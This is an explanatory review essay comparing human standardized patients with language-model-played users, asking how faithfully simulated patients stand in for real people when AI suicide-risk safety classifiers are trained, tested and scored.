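# How faithfully simulated patients represent real users in AI safety training data

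## Simulated patients, simulated users and safety classifiers

A simulated patient is a person, or more recently a language model, playing someone with a health problem. Medical schools have hired people to play patients since the 1960s. Much later, AI developers began having language models write the user's side of chatbot conversations, often as someone depressed or suicidal. They use these conversations to build and test safety classifiers, which are models that label a message or conversation as showing a risk, such as suicidal intent. A safeguard can then act, for instance by displaying a crisis line. If the simulated users differ from real ones in ways that matter, the classifier may miss people who need help, and its test scores may overstate how well it performs in use. Medical educators have debated for decades how well people playing patients represent real ones.

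### Actors in the clinic

In 1963 Howard Barrows, a neurologist at the University of Southern California, recruited a woman to play "Patty Dugger", a paraplegic patient with multiple sclerosis. He modelled her on a real patient at Los Angeles County Hospital, according to I.M. Matters' *The role of a lifetime in medical education*. Many colleagues thought the method too Hollywood, and *Finding Flourishing in Neurology* describes the animosity of faculty who doubted that students could learn from "fake" patients. The practice spread despite these doubts, and Flanagan and Cummings (2023), in *Standardized Patients in Medical Education*, found that all but eight of 195 accredited US medical campuses advertised it.

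What Barrows called a "programmed patient" is now usually called a standardized patient (SP), a person trained to portray the same case in the same way each time. Kühne, Heinze and Weck (2020), in *Standardized patients in psychotherapy training and clinical supervision*, use "standardized" only for patients who are consistent in this way and "simulated" for any trained person playing someone with a diagnosed disease, though many writers use the two words interchangeably.

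An SP works from a case script, which sets out a personal background, the history of the present illness, family and social history, current medication and the correct reactions to parts of a physical examination. Rehearsal then reduces the differences between performers. For one set of cases, described in *An educational intervention to facilitate appropriate subspecialty referrals*, a senior cardiology fellow played the trainee doctor while the SPs, who were playing parents, practised until their answers were consistent. Performers still drift from the script, as in an example from I.M. Matters. An SP was playing a widow in her fifties who had new diabetes and was just starting to date again. The SP added that she was seeing someone much younger and having the time of her life. An alert student would start taking a sexual history at that point, and this student never got to show any knowledge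 of diabetes.

Schools use SPs mainly for teaching. Students can practise breaking bad news without hurting anyone, and the SP tells them afterwards how it felt to receive the news. Examinations use SPs for fairness, since every candidate faces the same case. The US medical licensing examination still used them this way in 2018.

Health researchers also use unannounced standardized patients. Each one visits a clinician who does not know which patient is the actor, and afterwards fills in a checklist of what the clinician did. The method depends on the clinician not spotting the actor. *Simulated patients and their reality* explains that when a clinician has misdiagnosed a real patient, researchers have nothing to compare the treatment with, because nobody knows what the patient needed, whereas they do know this for a scripted case. For a study in rural southwestern China, *Irrational Use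 of Medicine in the Treatment of Presumptive Asthma*, researchers recruited five local women of about 25 and trained them for roughly two weeks to present one asthma case. They had the women examined beforehand to make sure that no real symptoms would interfere, and taught them set phrases for refusing invasive procedures.

Aung, Montagu and colleagues (2012), in *Validation of a New Method for Testing Provider Clinical Quality*, list fever, other visible physical signs and illnesses in children as things actors cannot simulate. Psychiatric symptoms are easier to act because much of the evidence for them is what the patient says. In a text conversation with a chatbot, the patient's words are the only evidence.

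### A language model as the user

A simulated user is a language model prompted or trained to write the user's side of a conversation with an AI system. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicidal users, describes in unusual detail how simulated users are built.

They begin with personas, which are written descriptions of the characters the model plays, similar to an SP's case script. Clinicians set the mix of 100 personas at 30% high suicide risk, 30% medium, 30% low and 10% none. The team then assigned age, gender, financial stress, social isolation, past suicidal thoughts, readiness to disclose and other traits at random, each independently of the rest. This produces a wide range of personas but ignores how such traits tend to occur together in real people. Two language models supplied biographical details and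 sample phrases, and clinicians checked the list.

Next, the model receives a system prompt, the standing instructions given before a conversation starts. The prompt tells the model to play the persona as accurately as it can and to match the persona's language and tone. The model and the chatbot then exchange messages, for at most 30 turns in the recommended set-up. Finally, in VERA-MH, a second language model, the "judge", labels the conversation by answering up to 35 questions about the chatbot's conduct. In other projects, clinicians do the labelling, or the judge labels the user's messages instead of the chatbot's conduct.

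The closest equivalent to an SP's rehearsal is the developers' rewriting of the simulated user's instructions. Belli and colleagues' early simulated users wrote several flawless paragraphs at a time, described their states of mind between asterisks like stage directions, and thanked the chatbot profusely. So the team instructed them to stop once the conversation seemed unlikely to give them anything more useful, and many conversations now end in apparent frustration. Much of a simulated user's behavior therefore reflects its developers' decisions about what users are like.

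Simulated patients can be based more closely on real people. For *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) built 200 patient profiles from mental health posts on Reddit. But only 536 of the 1,200 profile attributes came from the posts. The team inferred the others or drew them from population statistics, and a language model wrote all of the patients' dialogue.

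### Training data, test set, live test

Such conversations are used at three points in safety work, and *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) illustrates all three. The project built small classifiers that label each user message in a mental health chat as safe, a self-harm risk or a risk of harm to others.

To produce the training data, GLM-4.6 played patients in about 300 scenarios written with clinical experts, while another model played the therapist. GLM-4.6 then labelled 5,812 user turns, 38% of them as unsafe. Because the same model did both, if it has learned only a narrow range of the ways suicidal people write, it will generate messages within that range and then treat them as realistic.

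For the test set, ten licensed psychologists each held 25-minute conversations with a therapy chatbot while playing patients of seven types. Three other psychologists labelled 1,134 of the resulting user turns and judged 3.7% of them, about 42, to be unsafe. This is the part of the project closest to the SP tradition, though here the role-played patients are used to test a classifier.

The live test ran the classifier inside a working chatbot. Model-played patients followed 145 attack scripts five times each, chatting about ordinary stress until a set turn, when they raised a crisis such as a concrete suicide plan. With one chatbot, adding the smaller classifier cut the share of conversations that got no crisis response from 25.1% to 7.6%. A language model again did the scoring, and no person in distress took part at any of the three points.

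### Why not use real conversations?

Crises are rare in chatbot conversations. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) had clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations from Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, and six contained suicidal thoughts or self-injury. At that rate, a team would have to read about 50,000 conversations to find 500 such cases. The total number of crises can still be large. Belli and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure of 1.2 million people a week who express suicidal intent or plans to ChatGPT.

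Privacy and cost are also reasons to use simulated patients. People in crisis tell chatbots things that few would want annotators or the public to read. Areias and colleagues could publish all their profiles and conversations because no real patients were involved. Belli and colleagues rejected human role-players partly because they are expensive and do not scale, and put the cost of testing one chatbot with simulated users at around $220.

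The ethical argument for simulation seems largely undisputed. Nobody should learn how an untested system treats suicidal people by letting them try it. Simulation also permits comparisons that would be indefensible with a real person. For example, Areias and colleagues ran each conversation up to the first confirmed sign of danger, then split it into two branches, one with their safeguard and one without.

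Medical schools give much the same reasons for hiring actors. *Simulated patients in medical education*, a survey of German-speaking countries, lists availability, repeatability, reliable examinations and ethical acceptability in difficult scenarios.

### Reading a classifier's scores

A language model screened the 600 Ash conversations for signs of suicide risk or self-injury and flagged 11. Clinicians, who did not see the model's results, found six real cases, all among the 11.

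Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the screen catches: six out of six, or 100%, though with so few cases the 95% confidence interval reaches down to 54%. Specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it leaves alone: 589 out of 594, or 99.2%. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that turn out to be right, and here it was six out of 11, or 54.5%. Nearly half the alarms were false in spite of the excellent specificity, because harmless conversations outnumbered the others by 99 to one. Writing *p* for the proportion of real cases, the relation is:

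PPV = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

The effect of *p* is large. When Farinhas and colleagues' bigger classifier is set to catch 90% of unsafe turns, it wrongly flags 3.1% of safe ones. With those rates held fixed, about 95% of its flags would, by the formula, be correct if 38% of turns were unsafe, as in the training data. That share would fall to about 53% at the test set's 3.7%, and to about 3% if one turn in a thousand were unsafe.

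A classifier usually produces a score, and its developers choose the threshold above which it raises a flag. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On the same test, the larger MindGuard classifier reached 0.982 and Llama Guard 3, a general-purpose safeguard, reached 0.970. Despite this small difference, Llama Guard 3 raised about twice as many false alarms at 90% sensitivity. AUC also doesn't account for how rare real cases are.

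A classifier is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the predicted thing happens. If it gives each of 100 messages a 20% chance of showing risk, about 20 of them do. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration for classifiers that look for chatbot behaviour such as claiming to have emotions. The classifiers were trained on chatbots' replies to simulated users. After the researchers adjusted the probabilities against human labels, predictions and outcomes differed by four to five percentage points on average. The researchers had deliberately enriched their conversations with the behaviour, so this figure may not hold for ordinary traffic.

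Depression severity needs its own scale, and a common one is the PHQ-9, a nine-item questionnaire. People rate how often in the past two weeks they have had problems such as little interest or pleasure in doing things, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). Totals range from 0 to 27, with 5, 10, 15 and 20 marking the start of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe symptoms. The questionnaire can also serve as a classifier. A cut-off of 10 has detected major depression with a sensitivity of 0.71 to 0.87 and a specificity of 0.88 to 0.95, according to a Swedish trial report, *Evaluation of the Teaching Recovery Techniques community-based intervention for unaccompanied refugee youth*.

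### Where the analogy stops

SPs serve mainly to teach and examine students, and sometimes to assess practising clinicians. Both groups use their own judgement. A doctor who sees an unconvincing portrayal of depression has met depressed people before and can discount the acting. Students have less experience, but they go on to see real patients, and Kühne and colleagues state that SPs approximate clinical encounters and may not replace them.

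A classifier learns what patients sound like from its training data. It still learns from labelled examples how to tell a sad message from a dangerous one, even though Farinhas and colleagues built theirs on an existing general safety model. The SP who gave the widow she was playing a younger lover spoiled one student's lesson. But if a patient model habitually announced suicidal intent in complete sentences, the habit would appear in thousands of training turns, and the classifier could learn it as a sign of danger.

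The evidence on SPs therefore carries over most directly to test sets and live tests, where simulated users test a system that already exists. For training data, it can suggest which parts of a portrayal are likely to be wrong, but not how those errors will affect a classifier. Measuring that effect requires experiments on classifiers, and the figures that developers publish are often hard to interpret. ROOST's *Mila’s Suicide Prevention Guardrail* announces a classifier trained on synthetic data to catch chatbot replies that encourage suicide. Its precision and recall (positive predictive value and sensitivity) were near perfect on 1,200 synthetic examples held back from training, but recall was about 0.89 on a smaller handcrafted set of indirect and coded cases. The drop may come from the synthetic training data or from the handcrafted cases being harder.

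## Whether observers can tell simulated patients from real ones

An obvious way to check a simulated patient is to see whether someone who knows real patients can tell the difference. Medical educators call the quality being tested authenticity, and *The authenticity of simulated patients in psychotherapy training and research* (Ay-Bryson, 2021) adopts a strict definition of it, the "impossibility of distinguishing SPs from (real) patients". Fidelity is how closely simulated people match real ones on measured features, both individually and as a population. Trained actors often pass as patients, but this is weaker evidence of fidelity than it seems. Teams that build model-played patients often use a weaker test, asking raters how realistic a portrayal seems without giving them a real patient to compare it with.

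### In the consulting room

Every visit by an unannounced SP tests whether the clinician can tell the SP from a real patient. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* (Hrisos, Eccles and colleagues, 2009) reviewed six reports in which SPs recorded what clinicians did. Three gave a detection rate, all 3%. But all three describe 160 visits to 20 primary care physicians at two outpatient clinics, so they appear to be reporting on the same visits. A 3% rate would be about five of those visits. The SPs portrayed patients with back pain, diabetes, chronic lung disease and coronary artery disease, all routine in such a clinic.

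A Chinese study, *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine* (Song, Gong and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to a chatbot's situation because its patients and doctors exchanged only text and pictures. Ten college students, none of them studying medicine, trained for a week and then consulted 594 doctors online about hives or an absent child's diarrhoea. No doctor voiced suspicion, so the researchers counted the detection rate as zero. That count would miss any doctor who was suspicious but didn't say so. Only 321 of the consultations ended in a diagnosis, a prescription or a referral, and in the other 273 a suspicious doctor would have been hard to tell from a busy one.

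Many research teams don't report how often their simulated patients were detected. *A systematic review of the use of unannounced standardized patients* (2025) covered 128 articles and found no information on detection in 48 of them. If teams are more willing to publish low detection rates than high ones, the published rates understate how often simulated patients are detected.

A more basic reason for caution is that doctors in a clinic expect patients and have little cause to look for actors. A low detection rate shows only that nothing in the portrayal was odd enough to overcome that expectation. Going unnoticed in this way is enough for a study of doctors' ordinary behaviour, but it is much easier than passing as real when someone has been asked to pick out the actor.

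### Blind comparisons on video

For mental illness, several teams have used a harder test, showing raters recordings of both actors and patients. In *Actors’ Portrayals of Depression to Test Interrater Reliability in Clinical Trials*, the actors worked from scripts based on clinical ratings of depression at three points during treatment. Four experienced raters watched two actors and two patients and guessed which were which. They did no better than chance and were equally confident in their right and wrong guesses. Because they saw only two actors, the result may mainly reflect those actors' skill.

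Wündrich, Philipsen and colleagues planned a larger comparison in *Communication skills training in Psychiatry and Portraying psychiatric diseases* (2009). They filmed six simulated patients and six real ones in standardized interviews of 10 to 12 minutes, matching the two groups as closely as they could. The disorders were depression, schizophrenia, obsessive-compulsive disorder and borderline personality disorder. Psychiatrists who did not know which patients were simulated would then judge the videos.

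In *Can Psychotherapy Trainees Distinguish Standardized Patients From Real Patients?*, Ay-Bryson, Weck and colleagues summarise a 2012 study by Wündrich and colleagues. Experienced psychiatrists labelled each person as a standardized patient (SP), a real patient or unsure. They failed to detect the SP in 70 of 114 judgements of SPs (61%). Wündrich and colleagues took this as a sign that SPs can be highly authentic after proper training, which lasted about four hours in their study.

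The same figures mean that the psychiatrists identified the SP 39% of the time, about 13 times the rate in the American clinics. That rate shows they could tell SPs from real patients only if they mistook real patients for actors less often. They probably weren't only guessing, since they rated the SPs as less authentic overall than the patients.

They also rated the SPs significantly higher than the patients on two other items, "case is typical" and "symptoms are obvious to students". The actors' symptoms were thus easier to recognise than those of real patients with the same disorders. This is useful for teaching, but a classifier trained on such portrayals learns from few examples of people whose symptoms are hard to see.

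Actors with less preparation are easier to tell from real patients. In a 2002 study that Ay-Bryson, Weck and colleagues describe, SPs had one training session and an outline of the case, and improvised the rest. Students who interviewed them could usually tell that they were SPs. Of the students who believed they were talking to an SP, 91% felt less empathy for that person.

### The Potsdam scale and the trainee study

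These studies asked raters for a single overall judgment. At the University of Potsdam, Ay-Bryson developed a more detailed measure, the Authenticity of Patient Demonstrations scale. Raters score ten statements, such as "The person describes disorder-specific symptoms appropriately", from 0 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree).

To test the scale, 97 psychotherapists, most of them still in training, watched two three-minute clips of SPs playing a depressed patient, one authentically and one not. The scores for the two clips differed by 2.35 standard deviations. Raters also gave the authentic SP a higher average score when they saw that clip second (2.65) than when they saw it first (2.35), so a portrayal can seem more authentic when it follows a poor one.

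The test showed that the scale distinguishes a good performance from a poor one, but because neither clip included a real patient, it did not show whether the scale distinguishes simulated patients from real ones. A real patient who describes their symptoms vaguely, or forgets half of them, could even lose points for authenticity on the item quoted above.

Ay-Bryson, Weck and colleagues then used the scale on both SPs and real patients. They filmed six five-minute conversations in which the same psychotherapist explored a situation typical of depression. Four were with women in their twenties who had trained for 12 hours, including homework, to play someone in a first depressive episode. The other two were with patients of about the same age in treatment for depression. The 28 raters were nearly all trainee psychotherapists, on average less than nine months into their training. Nobody told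 them that some of the six people were acting.

Raters scored four simulated patients and two real ones for authenticity. The simulated patients averaged 2.10 and the real patients 2.01. The raters put the likelihood of being a real patient at 51% for the simulated patients and 55% for the real ones. The highest authenticity score went to a simulated patient and the lowest to a real one.

Ay-Bryson, Weck and colleagues found no significant difference in how authentic SPs and patients seemed to trainees, but this does not establish their conclusion that the trainees could not distinguish the two. The study may have had too little data to detect a difference. The 95% confidence interval ran from the SPs seeming 0.75 standard deviations more authentic than the patients to their seeming 0.33 less authentic. Showing that two groups are practically the same requires an equivalence test, in which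 researchers decide beforehand what size of difference would be too small to matter and then test whether the true difference is smaller than that. With a limit of 0.3 standard deviations, this study would have failed the test. The researchers partly acknowledge this problem and recommend equivalence tests with larger samples.

The study also had only two patients, a weakness that adding raters would not fix. The interval mostly reflects how much the 28 raters differed from one another, and a third patient could have changed the patients' average considerably. The figures of 51% and 55% are also close to what people say when they have no idea, so the trainees seem to have been unsure about everybody.

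The SPs' trainers explained that authentic SPs present cases more typically than real patients do, and that students often find such portrayals easier to grasp. An SP who followed this advice could score very well on authenticity while becoming less like real patients.

### Who is rating

In *Simulation Training in Psychiatry for Medical Education*, Piot, Attoe and colleagues (2021) distinguish authentic portrayals from valid ones. They point out that authenticity depends on the rater's perception, and most students have little experience to draw on. A slightly caricatured patient who lacks a real patient's ambivalence and inner conflict may therefore convince a student but not an experienced psychiatrist. By this argument, first-year trainees were poorly placed to judge the Potsdam videos.

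In *Standardized patients in psychiatry*, Himmelbauer, Seitz and colleagues (2018) surveyed 529 medical students and 29 teachers in Vienna after classes with professional actors as standardized patients (SPs). Both groups were very satisfied, but here the students were more likely than the teachers to say that the SP had overacted and less likely to agree that the SP could be a real patient.

Himmelbauer and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the students' lack of clinical experience, and assume that a teacher would tell the students that real patients behave very similarly. They may be right, but the teachers were running the course and may have been inclined to think well of it. Neither group rated a real patient, so the survey can't show which of them was the better judge. Together, the Vienna survey and the argument about caricature suggest that inexperience makes ratings unreliable,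 but not always generous.

The Vienna actors played four roles: depression with suicidal tendencies, anxiety disorder, borderline personality disorder and somatoform disorder, in which psychological distress appears as physical symptoms. Some actors had said the borderline patient was hard to play, but the students gave their lowest marks to depression with suicidal tendencies, the role that matters most for a suicide-risk classifier.

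The gap was small, at about 0.2 points on a four-point scale compared with anxiety disorder and slightly less compared with somatoform disorder. The difference from the borderline role was not significant. The acting may not explain the gap. Himmelbauer and colleagues suggest that students may have marked the role down because apathy and withdrawal are hard to sympathise with, or that its script may have been worse than the others. There were too few teachers to analyse their marks role by role. The survey justifies little more than a closer look at portrayals of suicidal depression.

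### One convincing patient at a time

Better raters would still miss gaps in the range of patients simulated, because they judge portrayals one at a time. Suppose a developer produced 10,000 training conversations with characters like the four Potsdam SPs, all women in their twenties in a first episode of depression. A psychiatrist could find any of these conversations convincing, since such patients exist, but the full set would contain no older men and nobody with recurrent depression. Finding such gaps requires comparing the whole simulated group with a whole group of real patients.

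Authenticity ratings can make the problem worse if a developer uses them to filter out the portrayals that seem least real. In the Potsdam study, the person rated least authentic of the six was a real patient, whom such a filter would have removed. If raters tend to mark down real people who show their illness in untypical ways, the filter will narrow the data towards textbook cases.

### How developers rate model-played patients

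Developers of model-played patients have mostly adopted this approach, usually without the real patients. In a careful recent example, *PatientAct*, Sabour, NG and colleagues (2026) wanted to correct the tendency of simulated therapy clients to cooperate too readily. Their client's trust in the therapist rises and falls, and the client withholds painful memories until that trust is high enough. Before each reply, the system also chooses an emotional reaction and a behaviour, such as changing the subject.

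Ten annotators with a background in psychology first read 12 client profiles each. They rated the profiles 4.43 out of 5 for clinical plausibility and 4.2 for seeming like distinct individuals rather than variations on a template. The second rating compares clients with one another instead of judging each case alone, but a dozen clients can be very different and still be a poor sample of the people who seek help.

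The annotators then compared PatientAct with three earlier systems, Patient-ψ, AnnaAgent and ConsistentMI. All four played clients in the same 40 situations, half involving depression and half anxiety, and talked to the same model-played therapist for 15 turns. Three annotators rated each of 80 of the 160 conversations without knowing which system had produced it. The language model GPT-5.4 rated all 160 using the same guidelines.

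The human raters ranked PatientAct first on all five qualities they scored. On "behavioural realism", or how closely the client resembled a real person in therapy, PatientAct averaged 4.15 and the next best system averaged 3.52. Their agreement with one another was moderate, at 0.41 to 0.53 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

The model judge's ratings differed from the human ratings. The table gives the average scores for three of the five qualities, with the human rating before the judge's. The last row shows PatientAct without the step that chooses a reaction and a behaviour before each reply.

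| System | Pace of disclosure (human / judge) | Quality of resistance (human / judge) | Behavioural realism (human / judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient-ψ | 3.65 / 4.60 | 3.02 / 2.98 | 3.52 / 3.60 |
| AnnaAgent | 3.50 / 4.05 | 3.08 / 2.92 | 3.37 / 3.23 |
| ConsistentMI | 3.05 / 3.33 | 3.15 / 3.83 | 2.83 / 3.17 |
| PatientAct | 4.15 / 4.42 | 3.82 / 3.25 | 4.15 / 3.85 |
| PatientAct, reaction step removed | 3.75 / 4.75 | 2.98 / 3.45 | 3.55 / 3.92 |

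Among the four complete systems, the judge preferred Patient-ψ for the pace at which clients opened up and ConsistentMI for how they resisted the therapist. It agreed with the annotators that PatientAct was the most realistic. But it preferred the cut-down version to the full one on all five qualities, the opposite of the annotators' preference. A team that relied on the judge would have removed a component that made its clients more convincing to people.

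Across the conversations, the correlation between the judge's ratings and human ratings ranged from 0.09 for coherence to 0.37 for emotional authenticity. Sabour and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.4 favours text close to its own default style, since a related model, GPT-4o, played the clients. If so, the problem resembles the one in MindGuard, where one model both wrote and labelled the patients' messages.

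The human ratings are better evidence, but they only rank simulators against one another. The study included no transcripts of real therapy, so nobody knows what a real client would have scored. The two real patients in Potsdam averaged about two-thirds of the maximum on their scale. If real clients also scored well below the maximum on this study's scale, a higher rating would not always mean a closer match to a real client.

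In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) had experts question the simulated patients themselves, which lets a rater probe for weaknesses. The team turned psychiatric case records into detailed patient profiles for a language model to play. For comparison, the same model also played each case directly from the record. Two psychology experts conducted 60 interviews, covering both versions of 30 cases, without knowing which version they were interviewing.

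The raters gave the patients with detailed profiles an average of 4.50 out of 5 for overall authenticity and the others 3.47. They noted excessive disclosure in 3 of 30 interviews with the first group and 11 of 30 with the second, and artificial expression in 2 of 30 and 12 of 30. These differences are large, but there were only two raters, and they used a form that the team had designed for the study and not validated. Mohammadi and colleagues state that the comparison does not establish equivalence to real patients.

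The experts' first diagnosis matched the intended one in 29 of the 30 interviews with the detailed patients, compared with 24 of 30 for the simpler version. Mohammadi and colleagues count this in favour of the detailed profiles, and it does show that the model followed its assigned case. But patients who displayed their disorders more clearly than real people do would also be easy to diagnose. The model that wrote the profiles was given the diagnostic requirements for each disorder, and the psychiatrists who watched the videos by Wündrich and colleagues found the same kind of clarity in the actors.

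## Whether clinicians' performance with simulated patients predicts performance with real ones

An actor whose symptoms are too typical may still be good for testing clinicians if clinicians who do well with the actor also do well with real patients. Predictive validity is how well results with simulated people forecast results with real ones. To measure it, researchers record the same clinicians with actors and with real patients, score both sets of recordings by the same rules and compare the scores, without having to judge how realistic the actors seemed.

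### Level and ranking

Clinicians' scores with simulated patients can match their scores with real ones in level, in ranking, in both or in neither. If every clinician scores exactly one point higher with simulated patients, the ranking is correct but every score is too high. If half the clinicians score a point higher with simulated patients and the other half score a point lower, the average is correct but the ranking may be badly wrong.

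The correlation coefficient, *r*, is about ranking. It is 1 when the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, and adding a point to everyone's score with actors would not change it. If scores follow the usual bell-shaped distribution, a clinician in the top half with actors has this chance of also being in the top half with real patients:

chance = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

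That is 50% when *r* is 0, 59% when it is 0.27, 63% when it is 0.4 and 77% when it is 0.75.

### Vets, farmers and actors

Much of the evidence concerns motivational interviewing, a counselling style in which the clinician draws out the client's own reasons for changing a habit instead of pressing for change. Raters score recorded sessions for adherence (how closely the clinician follows the method) and competence (how well the clinician applies it).

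*Correspondence of Motivational Interviewing Adherence and Competence Ratings* (Decker, Carroll and colleagues, 2012) compared role-played sessions with sessions with real clients. *Clinician motivational interviewing skills in 'simulated' and 'real-life' consultations differ* (Bard, Forsberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that the correlations in that study were only 0.05 to 0.27, and that agreement was poor between the two kinds of session on whether clinicians met the performance standard. By the formula above, role-plays with correlations this low would put a clinician in the correct half 52% to 59% of the time, little better than the 50% expected by chance.

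Imel and colleagues, whose 2014 study Bard and colleagues also summarise, found a stronger average correlation of 0.4 for adherence, with a range from 0.04 to 0.75. They also found that adherence scores varied much less from one SP to another than from one real client to another. This is what a case script is for. But it also means that a score from one real session depends heavily on which client happened to turn up, and this lowers the correlation even if the clinician's underlying skill is the same in both settings. The standard formula for this effect is:

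observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability with actors × reliability with real clients)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between clinicians. If it were 0.5 in both settings, a true correlation of 0.8 would be measured as 0.4. Imel and colleagues' average is therefore compatible with simulated patients ranking clinicians fairly well. Decker and colleagues' lowest correlation, 0.05, is harder to explain by low reliability, since correcting for it would raise the figure only to 0.1.

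Bard and colleagues' own study followed 36 Swedish vets who advise dairy farmers. A random half attended six workshops on motivational interviewing before recording any consultations, and the other half recorded theirs first. Each vet took three phone calls from actors playing farm staff, about a digestive disorder, udder health and calf diarrhoea. The actors improvised from a description of the farm and an instruction to be ambivalent at first about changing anything. The vets also recorded advisory visits to their own clients. Professional coders rated the 106 simulated consultations and 170 real ones without knowing who the vets, clients or actors were.

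The table shows some of the average scores. The first three measures are ratings from 1 to 5, and the others are counts per 20 minutes. All of these differences were statistically significant.

| Measure | With actors | With real clients |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership | 3.12 | 2.05 |
| Empathy | 2.95 | 2.27 |
| Drawing out the client's reasons for change | 2.63 | 1.58 |
| Seeking collaboration | 2.82 | 0.62 |
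| Asking permission before persuading | 3.37 | 0.99 |
| Questions | 9.84 | 15.46 |
| Giving information | 12.45 | 17.1 |
| Simple reflections (repeating back what the client said) | 2.53 | 5.61 |

The vets behaved more like experts giving instructions with real clients than on the phone calls with simulated ones, and their partnership score was more than a standard deviation lower. Judging their everyday work by the calls would have greatly overestimated their skill at motivational interviewing.

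The vets' ranking was more consistent between the phone calls and the farm visits. Bard and colleagues sorted the vets into four groups by training and skill, once for each setting, and only five of the 36 changed group. That figure overstates the agreement, because none of the 18 untrained vets got beyond the lowest skill level in either setting. All five who changed group were among the 18 trained vets. The researchers also set lower thresholds for the farm visits, because otherwise too few vets would have reached the higher groups. Still, if the phone calls had contained no information about the trained vets' skill, about 12 of the 18 would have changed group. One reason for the better result may be that each vet had three phone calls and usually four or five farm visits, so a single difficult client mattered less.

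Farmers whose vets were in the top group, as judged by the phone calls, also made 1.55 times as many remarks in favour of change as farmers with untrained vets. When the researchers grouped the vets by the farm visits instead, the figure was 1.48, so the phone calls predicted the farmers' remarks about as well as the visits did. However, the top group had only six vets, and the overall effect of skill group fell just short of significance with either grouping. Remarks in favour of change did not become a larger share of all the remarks for and against it, so these farmers may just have talked more.

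The two settings differed in more than the use of actors. The vets spoke to the actors by phone about one problem, and to farmers in person, often about several problems at once. The farmers were also existing clients, used to being told what to do. Vet and client were of the same sex in 81% of the simulated consultations and 44% of the real ones, and earlier research links same-sex pairs to more equal conversations. These differences make it impossible to tell how much of the gap came from the acting. This matters little for predicting performance with real clients, because role-plays usually also leave out the distractions and long-standing relationships of real work.

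When clinicians are tested with real clients later than with actors, forgetting can also be mistaken for a difference between actors and clients. In a study that Drug and Alcohol Findings (2013) summarises, trainee counsellors had improved when tested with an actor after a course. Four months later, their recordings with real clients were little better than those of untrained counsellors. Either the skills never carried over to real clients or the trainees had forgotten them by then.

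### When the averages match

Role-plays can also reflect how well trainees perform with real patients on average without reliably showing which trainees perform best. *Evaluating CBT Clinical Competence with Standardised Role Plays and Patient Therapy Sessions* (Liness, Beale and colleagues, 2019) followed 88 trainees in cognitive behavioural therapy. Their average scores in role-plays and in real therapy sessions both rose to the competence threshold during training and were still there a year later, but the relationship between the two scores was weak. Pairs of tutors agreed closely in their ratings, at 0.81 to 0.93 out of a possible 1, so careless rating can't explain the weak relationship. Differences between real patients could be part of the reason, as in the motivational interviewing studies. A course director could have used these role-plays to check that the training worked, but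 could not have used them with much confidence to decide which trainees were best with patients.

The best evidence that performance carries over comes from a nine-month course in Porto, described in *Teaching communication skills in clinical settings* (Carvalho, Pais and colleagues, 2014). The course ran in two successive years for 45 health professionals, mostly doctors and nurses. At three, six and nine months, each participant recorded a 25-minute first interview with an actor and another with one of their own patients. Teachers scored the recordings against a checklist of 25 communication tasks. Participants completed 65%, 71% and 66% of the tasks with actors, and 72%, 70% and 71% with real patients. The difference was not significant and, if anything, favoured the real patients.

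Pilnick, Trusson and colleagues (2018), in *Using conversation analysis to inform role play and simulated interaction*, take this as a sign that skills transfer from simulation to practice. It does count against the idea that clinicians always perform worse with real patients. But every interview, including those with real patients, counted towards the participants' grades. The study therefore shows that people can use their new skills with a real patient when a teacher will mark the recording, but it can't show whether they use them when nobody is recording.

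The checklist may also have missed differences, because it records whether a clinician did something, not how well. Carvalho and colleagues compared only averages. Their analysis treated the interviews with actors and with real patients as if they came from two separate groups of participants, so it cannot show whether those who did best with actors also did best with patients. As in the Potsdam study, the lack of a significant difference does not establish equivalence.

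### The same case on a screen and in the clinic

Clinicians may behave differently when they know they are being assessed, so it helps to compare a test they know about with one they don't. *The Agreement Between Virtual Patient and Unannounced Standardized Patient Assessments* (Zeng, Cai and colleagues, 2022) made this comparison in primary care clinics in seven Chinese provincial capitals. Unannounced standardized patients visited the clinicians first. At least a week later, the same clinicians worked through the same case with a "virtual patient", a computer program (not a language model) in which they searched for questions to ask and chose examinations and treatments. Of the 268 clinicians who had received a visit, 80 agreed to take the virtual patient test, which gave 146 pairs of scores.

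No real patients took part, so the unannounced visits have to stand in for everyday practice.

Zeng and colleagues used the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), which takes both level and ranking into account. If μ is the average score and σ the standard deviation, with *x* for the program and *y* for the visits, then:

CCC = 2*r*σ<sub>x</sub>σ<sub>y</sub> / (σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>² + (μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>)²)

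The measure of agreement reaches 1 only if every clinician gets the same score both times. A weak correlation or any difference between the average scores lowers it. The researchers regarded anything below 0.90 as poor. They found 0.37 for taking the medical history, 0.27 for physical examination, 0.22 for treatment and −0.03 for laboratory and imaging tests.

These low figures have different causes. For treatment, clinicians carried out an average of 20% of the necessary steps on the screen and 21% in the clinic, but agreement was only 0.24 because those who did well in one setting often did not do well in the other. For physical examination, the averages differed as well. Clinicians chose 34% of the necessary examinations on the screen but performed only 11% in the clinic.

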